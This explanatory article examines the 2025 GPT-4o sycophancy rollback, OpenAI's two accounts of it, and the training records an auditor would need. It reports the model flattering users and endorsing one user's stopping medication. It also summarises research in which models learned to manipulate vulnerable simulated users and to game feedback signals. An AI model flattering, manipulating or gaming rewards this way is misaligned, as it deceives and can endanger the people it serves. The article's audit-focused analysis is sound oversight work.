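# Post-training records as audit evidence in the 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

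## The April 2025 update and OpenAI's two explanations

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default language model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, agreed with them too readily and, in some of the replies that users posted online, encouraged dangerous decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It published a short explanation on 29 April and a much longer postmortem on 2 May. In them, OpenAI attributed the problem to how it had trained the model and to its decision to launch the update despite some of its own testers' doubts.

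About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, by OpenAI's count. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, but disputes over the model continue. In June 2026, a group of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on subjects including sycophancy, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). In July 2026, a California man sued over conversations he had with the model in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions*.

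### Sycophancy in the withdrawn version

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's own interests. CNN (2025) defined it more narrowly as the industry's term for models that fit their responses to what the user seems to believe. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the postmortem of 2 May, describes the April update's behaviour more broadly, listing not only flattery but also validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. The difference matters to anyone checking the company's testing, because a test for the narrow kind of sycophancy can miss the rest. For example, a model might refuse to agree that two and two make five but still congratulate the same user on quitting a job in a rage.

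The best-known examples come from users. One person told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening. ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." Another claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster, in a spoof of the trolley problem. CNN reported that ChatGPT told this user the choice was not "wrong", only "revealing". A third user presented a gag plan to sell excrement on a stick. ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

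These replies are weak evidence of how the model behaved in general. They reached the press through posts and screenshots, and OpenAI declined to comment on the medication case when the BBC asked (Gerken, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*). A screenshot usually leaves out the earlier conversation and any personal instructions the user had given ChatGPT, either of which could have changed the reply. A handful of striking cases also cannot show how often the model answered this way. OpenAI's admission that the update made GPT-4o "noticeably more sycophantic" is stronger evidence, although neither of its posts quantifies the change.

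### How OpenAI trains an update

A language model like GPT-4o is first pre-trained on a very large body of writing to predict what text comes next. The resulting model can continue a passage but is an unreliable assistant. Further training, called post-training, makes it a more reliable one. OpenAI describes two stages of post-training.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, OpenAI prompts the model, scores its responses, and adjusts it so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

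The scores come from several sources, called reward signals. OpenAI says it considers, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. The choice and weighting of these signals shape how the trained model behaves.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model writes one response that lists the faults and another that praises the plan. A reward signal for accuracy would favour the first response, while one for user approval might well favour the second. The weights on these signals determine which response gets the higher total reward, and so which habit the training strengthens. The training can therefore produce a flattering model even if nobody at the company wants one.

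OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since the model's launch in May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness. The company runs new post-training for each update. Its engineers often test many small adjustments separately, combine them into a single model and then evaluate that model as a release candidate. The April candidate combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory (ChatGPT's ability to draw on earlier conversations with a user).

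OpenAI can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it, by editing the system prompt, the written instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. Edits take effect quickly, so this was OpenAI's first remedy in April.

### Timeline

The dates below come from OpenAI's postmortem unless the entry names another source.

- **Thursday 24 April 2025:** OpenAI starts the rollout.
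- **Friday 25 April:** OpenAI completes the rollout. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posts on X that the update improves "intelligence and personality", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025).
- **Sunday 27 April:** Altman writes that the "last couple" of updates have made the model too sycophantic, Entrepreneur reports. Late that night OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the problem.
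- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI begins a full rollback to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which takes about 24 hours.
- **Tuesday 29 April:** OpenAI publishes its first post. By late that day all users have the older version, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).
- **Friday 2 May:** OpenAI publishes the postmortem.

Press reports often say the update lasted four days, which is the time from the end of the rollout to the end of the rollback. Some users had the new version a day before the rollout ended.

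### The two posts compared

OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explains the problem in a few lines. The company had adjusted the model's default personality to make it feel more intuitive, but it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, the model drifted towards responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Much of the rest of the post covers remedies, such as changes to training and system prompts, wider evaluations and more user control over ChatGPT's personality. The post does not describe how OpenAI tested the update or decided to release it.

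Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, gave the same explanation in a public question session on Reddit within hours of the rollback. VentureBeat reports that she acknowledged that giving too much weight to short-term feedback was a mistake, and said of the company's approach, "We didn't bake in enough nuance."

In the postmortem, published three days after the first post, OpenAI describes how it trains an update and which checks a candidate goes through. It then explains what it thinks went wrong in training, why the checks missed the problem, and what it will change. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog note that takes its title from OpenAI's post, recalled criticising the first explanation as "relatively thin" and likened the second to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service goes down. The comparison seems fair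 as far as the form goes, but OpenAI described how the process was supposed to run and disclosed almost nothing that it had produced. The post included no test scores, no weights for the reward signals and no names of the people who approved the launch.

OpenAI's second explanation of the sycophancy was more tentative than the one it gave on 29 April, and it had more parts. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that a new signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse. It called this an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part".

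OpenAI was much more direct about the launch. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed prompts before real users see it, had generally looked good. The A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, had also looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, based on the users' reactions, and now described that decision as "the wrong call". The difference in tone is reasonable, because OpenAI already knew what it had decided, but finding out which training change caused a behaviour takes experiments, and it wrote the postmortem four days after it began the rollback.

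The two explanations can both be true, since too much weight on short-term feedback could be one of several changes that together caused the problem. But an investigator would need different evidence to test each one. If a single overweighted signal caused the problem, a training run without that signal should produce a much less sycophantic model. If the combination caused it, removing any one change might also help, or might do little, and the investigator would need results for several combinations. The posts also leave unclear whether thumbs ratings were new to this update. OpenAI presents them as a normal part of its training in the first post and as something the update added in the second.

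### The New York Times investigation

The main outside account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation from November 2025 (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, including executives, safety engineers and researchers. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The investigation is the source of the internal names HH, for the version that OpenAI released in April, and GG, for the late-March version that it restored.

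The sourcing varies from claim to claim. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite four employees for the claim that users in the A/B test preferred HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. They cite one member of the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone for the claim that the team thought HH felt off. They give no specific source for the cause of the failure. They write that employees gathered in an improvised "war room" on Monday 28 April, and that various teams examined what had gone into HH and traced the failure to training that had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked.

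This account is close to OpenAI's first explanation and is stated with more certainty than the postmortem, even though the inquiry it describes began four days before the postmortem appeared. Perhaps the teams became surer later, or perhaps the people interviewed were simplifying a result that had always been provisional. The newspaper and the company may not be independent sources on this point, because the employees and whoever wrote OpenAI's posts may have relied on the same internal analysis. The investigation adds most on matters that OpenAI left out, such as the number of competing versions and the weight that managers gave to daily use.

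### Audits, records and later accounts

In an audit, someone independent of the people responsible compares an organisation's claims with the evidence and reports whether the evidence supports them. The auditor of a model update might be a specialist firm, a regulator or a court-appointed expert. The auditor need not suspect OpenAI of lying, because a sincere explanation can still be wrong, especially one written in the week of the failure.

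Auditors give particular weight to records. A record is a document or data that people or machines produce in the course of the work, such as the settings of a training run, a table of test results, a tester's message to a colleague, or an approval with a name and date on it. If it dates from the event, it is a contemporaneous record. An account is given afterwards by someone who knows how things turned out, chooses what to include, and may have a reputation or a lawsuit to think about. OpenAI's statement that the model "felt" slightly off to some testers is part of an account. Any notes those testers made before the launch would be records, and they could be more or less alarming than OpenAI's summary.

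OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a public log of changes to the company's models, has an entry dated 25 April 2025 that lists better handling of memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to the way GPT-4o responds, but not a new reward signal. The entry is decent evidence of what OpenAI told the public about the update, and it supports the company's later admission that its release notes contained too little. It contains almost nothing about what the engineers had changed. The entry on the rollback, dated 29 April, links to the postmortem of 2 May, so OpenAI must have edited it after 29 April. That edit helps readers and is probably innocent, but it means that an auditor could not rely on the date of any entry in the log as proof of when OpenAI wrote the text.

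Outsiders have had little besides OpenAI's two posts to work with. In July 2025, four former technology officials of US federal agencies wrote in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. They asked who had authorised the update, which measurements and thresholds the company had used, and what its internal reports had recorded about sycophancy before the launch. OpenAI could answer most of these questions from its own files, if it kept them. For now, readers have to take the company's word that a combination of training changes weakened its main reward signal, that the tests before launch looked good, and that trial users' reactions persuaded it to launch.

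## Records of the reward signals and their weights

OpenAI's main technical claim about the April failure is that its changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". Nobody can check this by talking to the finished model, because the model doesn't contain a list of the scores used to train it. An auditor would need records of the training run, and which records they need depends on how training combines several scores into one.

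### From several scores to one target

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each response. The simplest way to get one from several reward signals is to multiply each signal's score by a weight and add the results:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r₁ is the first signal's score for the response, w₁ is the weight on that signal, and R is the total reward. OpenAI's mention of the "relative weighting" of its signals fits such a sum, but the company has not published its formula.

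Developers rarely maximise R alone. A model trained only to raise its score can drift into odd text that exploits flaws in the scoring, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the standard objective in this form:

average R − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities for its responses have moved from the starting model's. The number β sets how much weight training gives the reward relative to this divergence. When β is large, the new model can move further from the starting model, and high-scoring responses come to dominate. In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(βR) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

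Scaling matters because a weight multiplies the signal's scores. If one signal runs from 0 to 1 and another from −20 to 20, equal weights give the second far more influence. That influence depends on the gap between a signal's scores for different responses to the same prompt, because adding a constant to all of those scores would not change which response ranks highest.

The following example puts invented numbers on the earlier case of the weak business plan. The primary signal scores the frank answer 0.70 and the flattering one 0.50. The user signal scores them 0.50 and 0.80. If the user signal has weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are:

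frank: 0.70(1 − w) + 0.50w = 0.70 − 0.20w

flattering: 0.50(1 − w) + 0.80w = 0.50 + 0.30w

The two answers score equally at w = 0.40, and the flattering answer scores higher above that weight. If an engineer rescales the user signal so that its gap between the answers grows from 0.30 to 0.60, the primary signal still gives the frank answer a lead of 0.20(1 − w), but the user signal gives the flattering answer a lead of 0.60w. The flattering answer then scores higher when w is above 0.25.

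An engineer might also standardise both signals by subtracting each signal's average over the responses to a prompt and dividing by its standard deviation. With only two responses, the gap between their standardised scores is the same size for both signals, so the flattering response scores higher overall when the signal that favours it has a weight above 0.50.

| Scaling | Flattery wins when the user signal's weight exceeds | Winner at a weight of 0.30 |
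|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.40 | Frank answer |
| User signal's gap doubled | 0.25 | Flattering answer |
| Both signals standardised | 0.50 | Frank answer |

An auditor who found a weight of 0.30 in a settings file, with no note of the scaling, could not tell which answer training had favoured. The size of the effect also depends on the drift penalty. At a weight of 0.30 with the doubled gap, the flattering answer scores only 0.04 higher. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, a β of 10 would raise the chance of flattery to about 60%, and a β of 50 to about 88%.

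Real training runs have this problem too. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes an experiment that added the raw scores of two rewards, one between 0 and 1 and the other on a different scale. The second reward outweighed the first roughly tenfold in the training adjustments, and the first had almost no effect. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, adds the rewards and then standardises the total, which leaves the differences in scale inside the sum. *GDPO* (2026) proposes standardising each reward before adding them. OpenAI has not said which method it used for GPT-4o.

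### What "weakened the influence" could mean

OpenAI attributes the weakening to the changes "in aggregate" but does not say how, or whether, it measured influence. It could have meant at least four things by "influence".

The simplest explanation for the primary signal's weaker influence is a lower relative weight. Someone may have reduced the signal's weight directly or diluted it by adding another signal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of dilution. Researchers at Meta trained three versions of a chatbot with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. They gave a third signal, which predicted whether users would react with a heart emoji, a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The share of the total weight on helpfulness fell from 70% to 64% and then 54%, but an auditor who compared only the helpfulness weights would miss this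 because they were 0.7 in all three runs.

A second possibility is that the new signal had a larger spread, as in the example with the doubled gap. Standardising the total can make this worse. *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that when a training method divides the total by its spread, a signal with very large scores can dominate the divisor. The other signals then contribute less, even if their weights and scores are unchanged.

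The user signal may also have been easier to raise, because making a model's answers warmer is much easier than making them more accurate. Most of the gain in R could therefore come from the user signal even with sensible weights and scaling. In the data Han and colleagues collected, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Their models learned to end conversations, and the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% at the moderate weight and 2.8% at the highest, where the chatbot sometimes repeated its goodbyes turn after turn.

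Finally, the new signal may have overlapped with one already in the mixture. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that positively correlated rewards strengthen each other's influence on the total. For standardised signals, the covariance of signal k with the total is k's weight plus the sum of every other signal's weight times its correlation with k. In another invented example, the primary signal has a weight of 0.50 and two approval signals have 0.25 each. If the approval signals have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and none with the primary signal, each has a covariance with the total of 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.45, close to the primary signal's 0.50 despite having half its weight.

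The New York Times reported that OpenAI's teams found they had "weighted too heavily" the exchanges users liked. This could equally mean that a reward weight was set too high or that liked conversations made up too much of the training data, which would not appear among the reward weights. The distinction matters in practice because lowering a weight would do little about a signal that the model can easily raise at any weight.

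### Whether human approval rewards sycophancy

OpenAI's explanation also depends on the claim that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The research indicates that it sometimes does, but not always.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful response. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and the researchers used these labels to predict people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful responses. When the researchers optimised responses against the reward model used to train Claude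 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

A year later, Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models directly on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned manipulative tactics. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to them, the models learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else. Simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones, so the experiment shows that training on user feedback can produce manipulation but gives little evidence of how often it does.

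Shapira and colleagues found that, under the objective above, training increases agreement with users' false beliefs exactly when the starting model's agreeing responses tend to have high values of e^(βR). If training optimizes the reward only weakly, the condition is that agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones. If it optimizes strongly, a few flattering responses with extremely high scores can reverse the result, so an auditor would want the whole distribution of scores as well as the averages. If the starting model almost never agrees with a false belief, training has little sycophancy to amplify.

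To see how common the condition is, they took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored the responses with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. The reduction makes OpenAI's account more credible, since it shows that a reward signal can limit sycophancy, as OpenAI says its primary signal did.

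*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded responses from three collections of human preferences, separating cases where agreement was appropriate from cases where it was not. It subtracted how often people preferred the less validating response from how often they preferred the more validating one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (a website where visitors vote between two models' answers) and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has ratings from annotators in five countries. Much of the preference for validation came from cases where the user was right.

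The datasets differed most when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, which is the case that matters for GPT-4o. The gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less validating response. Chatbot Arena seems the most similar to ChatGPT's ratings, because ordinary users choose the responses they like. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback is most biased when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The comparison is not a proper test of that conjecture, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions.

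In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge, not on these preferences, and varied the judge's written instructions. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy. For each value, they trained one model with judge instructions that emphasised it and another with instructions that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%. The difference was 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps and grew throughout training. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

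That is a modest effect from a deliberately unfavourable selection, but it shows that a signal's name can mislead. The instructions for "social harmony", which another AI model had written, rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". An auditor could not learn this from a settings file that listed only the signal's name and weight.

The experiment by Han and colleagues is probably still the closest public one to OpenAI's update, because they tested their models on real users. Each version answered at least a million prompts. Heart reactions rose by 9.7% at the moderate weight and 28% at the highest, while average helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%. The responses became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The researchers measured tone rather than agreement with false claims, so the experiment supports the part of OpenAI's account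 about excessive warmth better than the part about validating doubts or fuelling anger.

Together, these studies make it likely that a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would push a model towards flattery. The effect varies too much with who gave the ratings and what they were rating to estimate how far it pushed GPT-4o.

### What the user-feedback data was

OpenAI says that the additional signal used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a February 2026 Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, describes a different kind of user feedback. People involved in the training told the Journal that OpenAI had collected millions of comparisons in which users chose between two similar answers to the same question, and had trained updates to GPT-4o on those choices.

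Both descriptions could be accurate. The article does not say which updates used the comparisons, and OpenAI may have used them for one signal and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for another. If the comparisons trained the primary signal, then the signal that had supposedly kept sycophancy in check was also based on user approval. OpenAI's explanation could still be right, but it would be more surprising, and an auditor should want to know why one kind of approval restrained flattery while another encouraged it.

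Thumbs ratings are voluntary, so they come from an unrepresentative set of conversations. Han and colleagues found that only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, and that hearts were concentrated in areas such as emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing. Thumbs ratings also depend on the user's mood and the topic as well as the quality of the answer. Comparisons keep the prompt fixed, but they mostly capture which answer looks better at first reading.

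Hearts and comparisons also lead to different reward scales. Han and colleagues trained their reward model to predict the probability of a heart, which lies between 0 and 1. A reward model trained on comparisons usually learns scores whose differences predict which answer people will choose, and those scores have no natural zero or upper limit. An engineer who combines the two must choose how to convert one scale to the other, and the worked example shows how much that choice can affect the result.

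Han and colleagues counted every response without a heart as a negative example. OpenAI has not said whether it did the same with responses that received no thumb, or used only the rated ones. If it counted unrated responses as negative, the signal would partly predict which conversations make people want to click. If it used only rated responses, the signal would predict whether people click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

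Another Meta team was more cautious about such data, even though it explicitly aimed to increase engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tried predicting hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user would continue the conversation. It used only the predictions of thumbs-up and continuation, and only to select examples for fine-tuning. It found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering, relied mainly on trained annotators' preferences, and called the use of user signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

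### What a reward-mixture record should contain

A good reward-mixture record would let an outsider recompute the total reward for any response at any point in training and learn why the engineers chose those settings. OpenAI's posts fall far short of this standard, which is unsurprising for public blog posts. An auditor would need to find out whether OpenAI's internal files meet it.

The record should start with the version and data source of every signal, including the full instructions for any AI judge. Developers retrain reward models, so a model can change substantially while keeping the same name. Nie and colleagues label each reward model with the date of its latest data. Their September 2024 model predicted annotators' choices correctly 72.5% of the time on that month's data but only 57.5% of the time on data from late December. In OpenAI's case, version records would show whether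 the primary signal changed between GG, the March version, and HH, the April version, and whether the thumbs signal was new. OpenAI's two posts are hard to reconcile on the second point.

If OpenAI kept the reward models themselves, an auditor could test the signals more directly by taking the reply to the user who had stopped taking medication, writing a more careful alternative, and scoring both with each signal. If the primary signal scored the careful reply higher across many such pairs, that would be good evidence that it had counteracted sycophancy. OpenAI has published the source of the thumbs signal, but not the name, version or data source of the primary one.

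The record should also describe how the engineers filtered and sampled the data. Han and colleagues report that they trained their heart-prediction model on a million examples and increased the share of hearts from about 0.1% to 10%. Oversampling like this tends to raise a model's predicted probabilities, so it can change a signal's scale before anyone sets a weight. They also found that the model penalised appropriate refusals. A safety filter on the data helped only slightly, so they left most of the data unfiltered and relied on the separate safety signal to compensate. OpenAI has published nothing about filtering, but comparable notes would show whether anyone there had looked for ratings that rewarded flattery, and which other signal, if any, they expected to counteract it.

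The record needs to include the exact scaling calculation, including whether the engineers standardised each signal or only the total, any limits on extreme scores, and the strength of the drift penalty. With these details, an auditor could tell whether a new signal with a given weight had a modest influence or dominated the training. OpenAI has published none of them.

The record of weights should cover the whole run and date each change, because engineers can adjust the weights partway through. It should also list the prompts to which each signal applied. Han and colleagues used separate sets of prompts for helpfulness, safety and hearts, so their weights divided the training effort between tasks. An auditor who assumed that the weights combined three scores for the same response would misread them. For the April update, the weights would show whether anyone had reduced the primary signal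 or only diluted it. An auditor could also use them to check OpenAI's 29 April promise to change how it uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". OpenAI did not say how it would measure satisfaction. If it meant whether people keep using ChatGPT, the change could be smaller than it sounds, since Han and colleagues found that users who gave more thumbs-up on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in the second week.

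Reward curves are probably the most informative item. They plot a signal's average score at regular intervals during training, ideally on a fixed set of prompts. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the user signal's curve should rise while the primary signal's curve flattens or falls. If both rose, either the primary signal kept its influence or it was bad at detecting flattery, and the published explanation would need revising either way. Nie and colleagues caught a failure with a similar comparison. Their twelfth version beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time according to a reward model for user conversations, but only 43.7% according to one for internal conversations. They concluded that they had overfitted to the user data, and now treat a large difference between the two win rates as a warning.

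An average training curve could look normal while the model manipulated a small minority of users, as in Williams and Carroll's experiment, so an auditor would also want separate curves for particular kinds of conversation, such as those about health or relationships. A curve also can't prove which change caused a rise during training. That requires a comparison with other training runs. OpenAI has published no such curves.

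The last item is the written reason for adding the signal, dated before the training began. By April 2025, Sharma and colleagues' paper had been public for about a year and a half, and Williams and Carroll had warned specifically about thumbs ratings five months earlier. The record could show whether OpenAI's engineers had considered this risk and what they planned to do about it, or whether they added the signal as one more promising experiment. Han and colleagues say they chose hearts because hearts were plentiful enough, correlated with continued use and easy to interpret, and they admit that the choice of a signal often begins with "vibes". The only reason in OpenAI's postmortem is that the signal is often useful, because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". That is a fair reason to penalise responses that people dislike, but a weak one for rewarding responses that get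 a thumbs-up, where flattery would be more likely to increase the reward.

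## Records of how separate training changes were combined

The April update included the user-feedback signal and changes to memory and data. OpenAI listed these "among others", so it did not name every change. Even if the records confirmed that each change "had looked beneficial individually", an auditor might be unable to explain the finished model, because changes that are harmless on their own can cause harm when combined.

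OpenAI has not explained how it combined the changes. It could have trained one model with all of them, applied them in successive stages, or trained several models and averaged their parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). If it averaged parameters, no single set of training settings would describe the released model, so an auditor would need the records of every run that went into it.

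Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that HH was one of many versions of GPT-4o that engineers created with "slightly different recipes", hoping to improve its abilities in science and coding and vaguer traits such as intuition. OpenAI then kept the handful with the highest scores on intelligence and safety tests. The rejected versions could be important evidence, because comparing them with HH might show what made HH different.

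### Why separate tests can miss the problem

Suppose engineers are considering three changes, A, B and C, and measure how often each trained model gives a sycophantic reply. The figures below are invented. The predicted rate for each combination is the baseline rate plus the separate effects of its changes.

| Changes in the run | Sycophantic replies | Prediction from separate effects | Surplus |
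|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 10% | – | – |
| A | 12% | – | – |
| B | 11% | – | – |
| C | 11% | – | – |
| A and B | 28% | 13% | 15 points |
| A and C | 13% | 13% | 0 |
| B and C | 12% | 12% | 0 |
| A, B and C | 29% | 14% | 15 points |

An auditor with records of only the baseline, the three single changes and the final model could tell that combining the changes added 15 points beyond their separate effects, but not which combination was responsible. With the paired runs, the auditor could trace the surplus to A and B, whose combined surplus of 28 − 12 − 11 + 10 = 15 points accounts for all of it.

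Engineers investigating a failure would probably remove one change at a time from the finished model, in runs called ablations. Removing A would cut the rate from 29% to 12%, and removing B would cut it to 13%, so whichever they removed first would look like the main cause. The two reductions add up to 33 points, but the entire update added only 19, which suggests that the effect of each change depends on the other.

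The separate tests could easily miss the smaller effects too. With 500 test prompts, the increase from 10% to 12% is about the same size as the standard error of the difference, so it could well be due to chance. OpenAI's launch process also had no sycophancy test, so "beneficial" presumably meant better on other measures.

Testing every combination of training changes quickly becomes impractical. Three changes require eight runs, while ten require 1,024. Testing only the pairs among ten changes would still take 45 runs, so any developer has to choose which interactions to check.

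The analysis by Shapira and colleagues suggests an ordinary way for two training changes to interact. New examples could make flattery more common in the starting model, while a new reward signal could make training favour it more strongly. If each change multiplied the odds of a flattering reply by ten, either one alone would raise a rate of 0.5% to about 5%, but both together would raise it to about 33%.

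Multiplying the odds would not explain the 28% in the invented table, however, because the small separate effects of A and B would combine to only about 13%. An auditor who found 28% should look for a more specific interaction. For example, memory might supply personal details that make praise more convincing, and a signal based on thumbs-up ratings might then reward that praise. OpenAI wrote that memory makes the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. That account fits such an interaction, but it also fits memory having had little to do with the failure.

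Real training experiments have produced surpluses nearly this large. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), compares two sources of preference data, which pairs better responses with worse ones. One source paired a large model's answers with a small model's, and the other used GPT-4.1 as a judge. The starting model scored 47.7 on a benchmark of difficult reasoning tasks. Used separately, the sources raised the score to 49.5 and 53.6. Used together, they raised it to 66.9, compared with the 55.4 predicted by adding the separate gains.

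Across all nine benchmarks in that comparison, the combined data scored slightly below the level predicted by adding the two datasets' separate effects, averaging 60.4 against a predicted 63.1. The average alone therefore doesn't show the large surplus in reasoning. The comparison is an imperfect test of interaction, because mixing two datasets can also change how much of each the model is trained on.

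The same researchers found the reverse of OpenAI's problem in another model. Preference tuning alone lowered its score on the reasoning benchmark from 84.1 to 83.7, and reinforcement learning alone lowered it to 83.2, but applying both raised it to 86.8. The differences are small and come from single runs, so chance may explain some of them. Still, a team that rejected every change that lowered the score on its own could have missed the improvement.

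### Three accounts of the cause

OpenAI's two posts and the New York Times investigation differ on the cause, and different ablation results would favour each account.

| Account | Results that would favour it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term feedback (OpenAI's first post) | Sycophancy falls sharply when a measure of longer-term satisfaction replaces the short-term one at the same weight | The replacement makes little difference |
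| Several changes jointly (OpenAI's postmortem) | Each change adds little alone, but some combination adds much more | One change alone reproduces most of the increase |
| Liked exchanges weighted too heavily (Hill and Valentino-DeVries) | The feedback change alone reproduces most of the increase, and lowering its weight steadily reduces it | The feedback change alone adds little |

Removing the user-feedback signal from the full update would do little to distinguish the three accounts, because under all three, sycophancy would fall. It would be more useful to add only that signal to the previous version. If the resulting model were nearly as sycophantic as HH, the joint explanation would look weak.

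The accounts could still be compatible. A weight on user feedback that was safe in March might have become too high once the engineers changed the data or another reward signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries would then be right about the weight, and OpenAI would be right that several changes mattered. To check this, an investigator would need to try several feedback weights both with and without the other changes.

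Some published evidence supports the idea that one reward can limit another's side effects. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a model only to follow precise instructions, higher scores on that task came with lower scores on a test of chat quality. Training on a mixture of tasks kept both scores high, which they attributed to the AI judge that rewarded good chat responses. Weakening such a reward could plausibly let the side effects return, although their experiment did not measure sycophancy.

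OpenAI's postmortem reported no ablation results and did not mention any paired runs or runs with one change removed. The research literature does not supply the missing evidence either. Shapira and colleagues describe the evidence on why this kind of training increases sycophancy as mostly observational, and say it often can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training method. They cite OpenAI's explanation as consistent with the research, but that does not independently confirm what happened to GPT-4o.

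### Existing records and new training runs

An investigator could diagnose the failure by examining records and models OpenAI already has, or by training new models. OpenAI's teams had four days between starting their inquiry and publishing the postmortem, which was enough time for short trial runs but probably not for a full set of ablations.

The rejected candidates may be the best existing evidence, because their differing recipes make them a rough experiment. If OpenAI kept the models, an auditor could run a sycophancy test on all of them without any new training, even if the test was designed after April 2025. If candidates with both the thumbs signal and the memory change were sycophantic, and candidates with only one of them were not, that would be good evidence of an interaction. But the engineers were trying to build a better model, not to isolate causes. If every candidate with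 the thumbs signal also had the fresher data, comparing the candidates could not separate the effects of the two.

New training runs can separate the effects of combined changes. Ettinger and colleagues' final reinforcement learning run for their first 32-billion-parameter model took about five days on 224 processors across 28 machines. At their price of $2 per processor-hour, it cost roughly $54,000. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight such runs and cost about $430,000, or about $1.3 million if each combination were run three times. That seems affordable after a serious failure, but a lot to spend on every routine update. OpenAI's costs could be much higher, but it has not published GPT-4o's size or the cost of an update.

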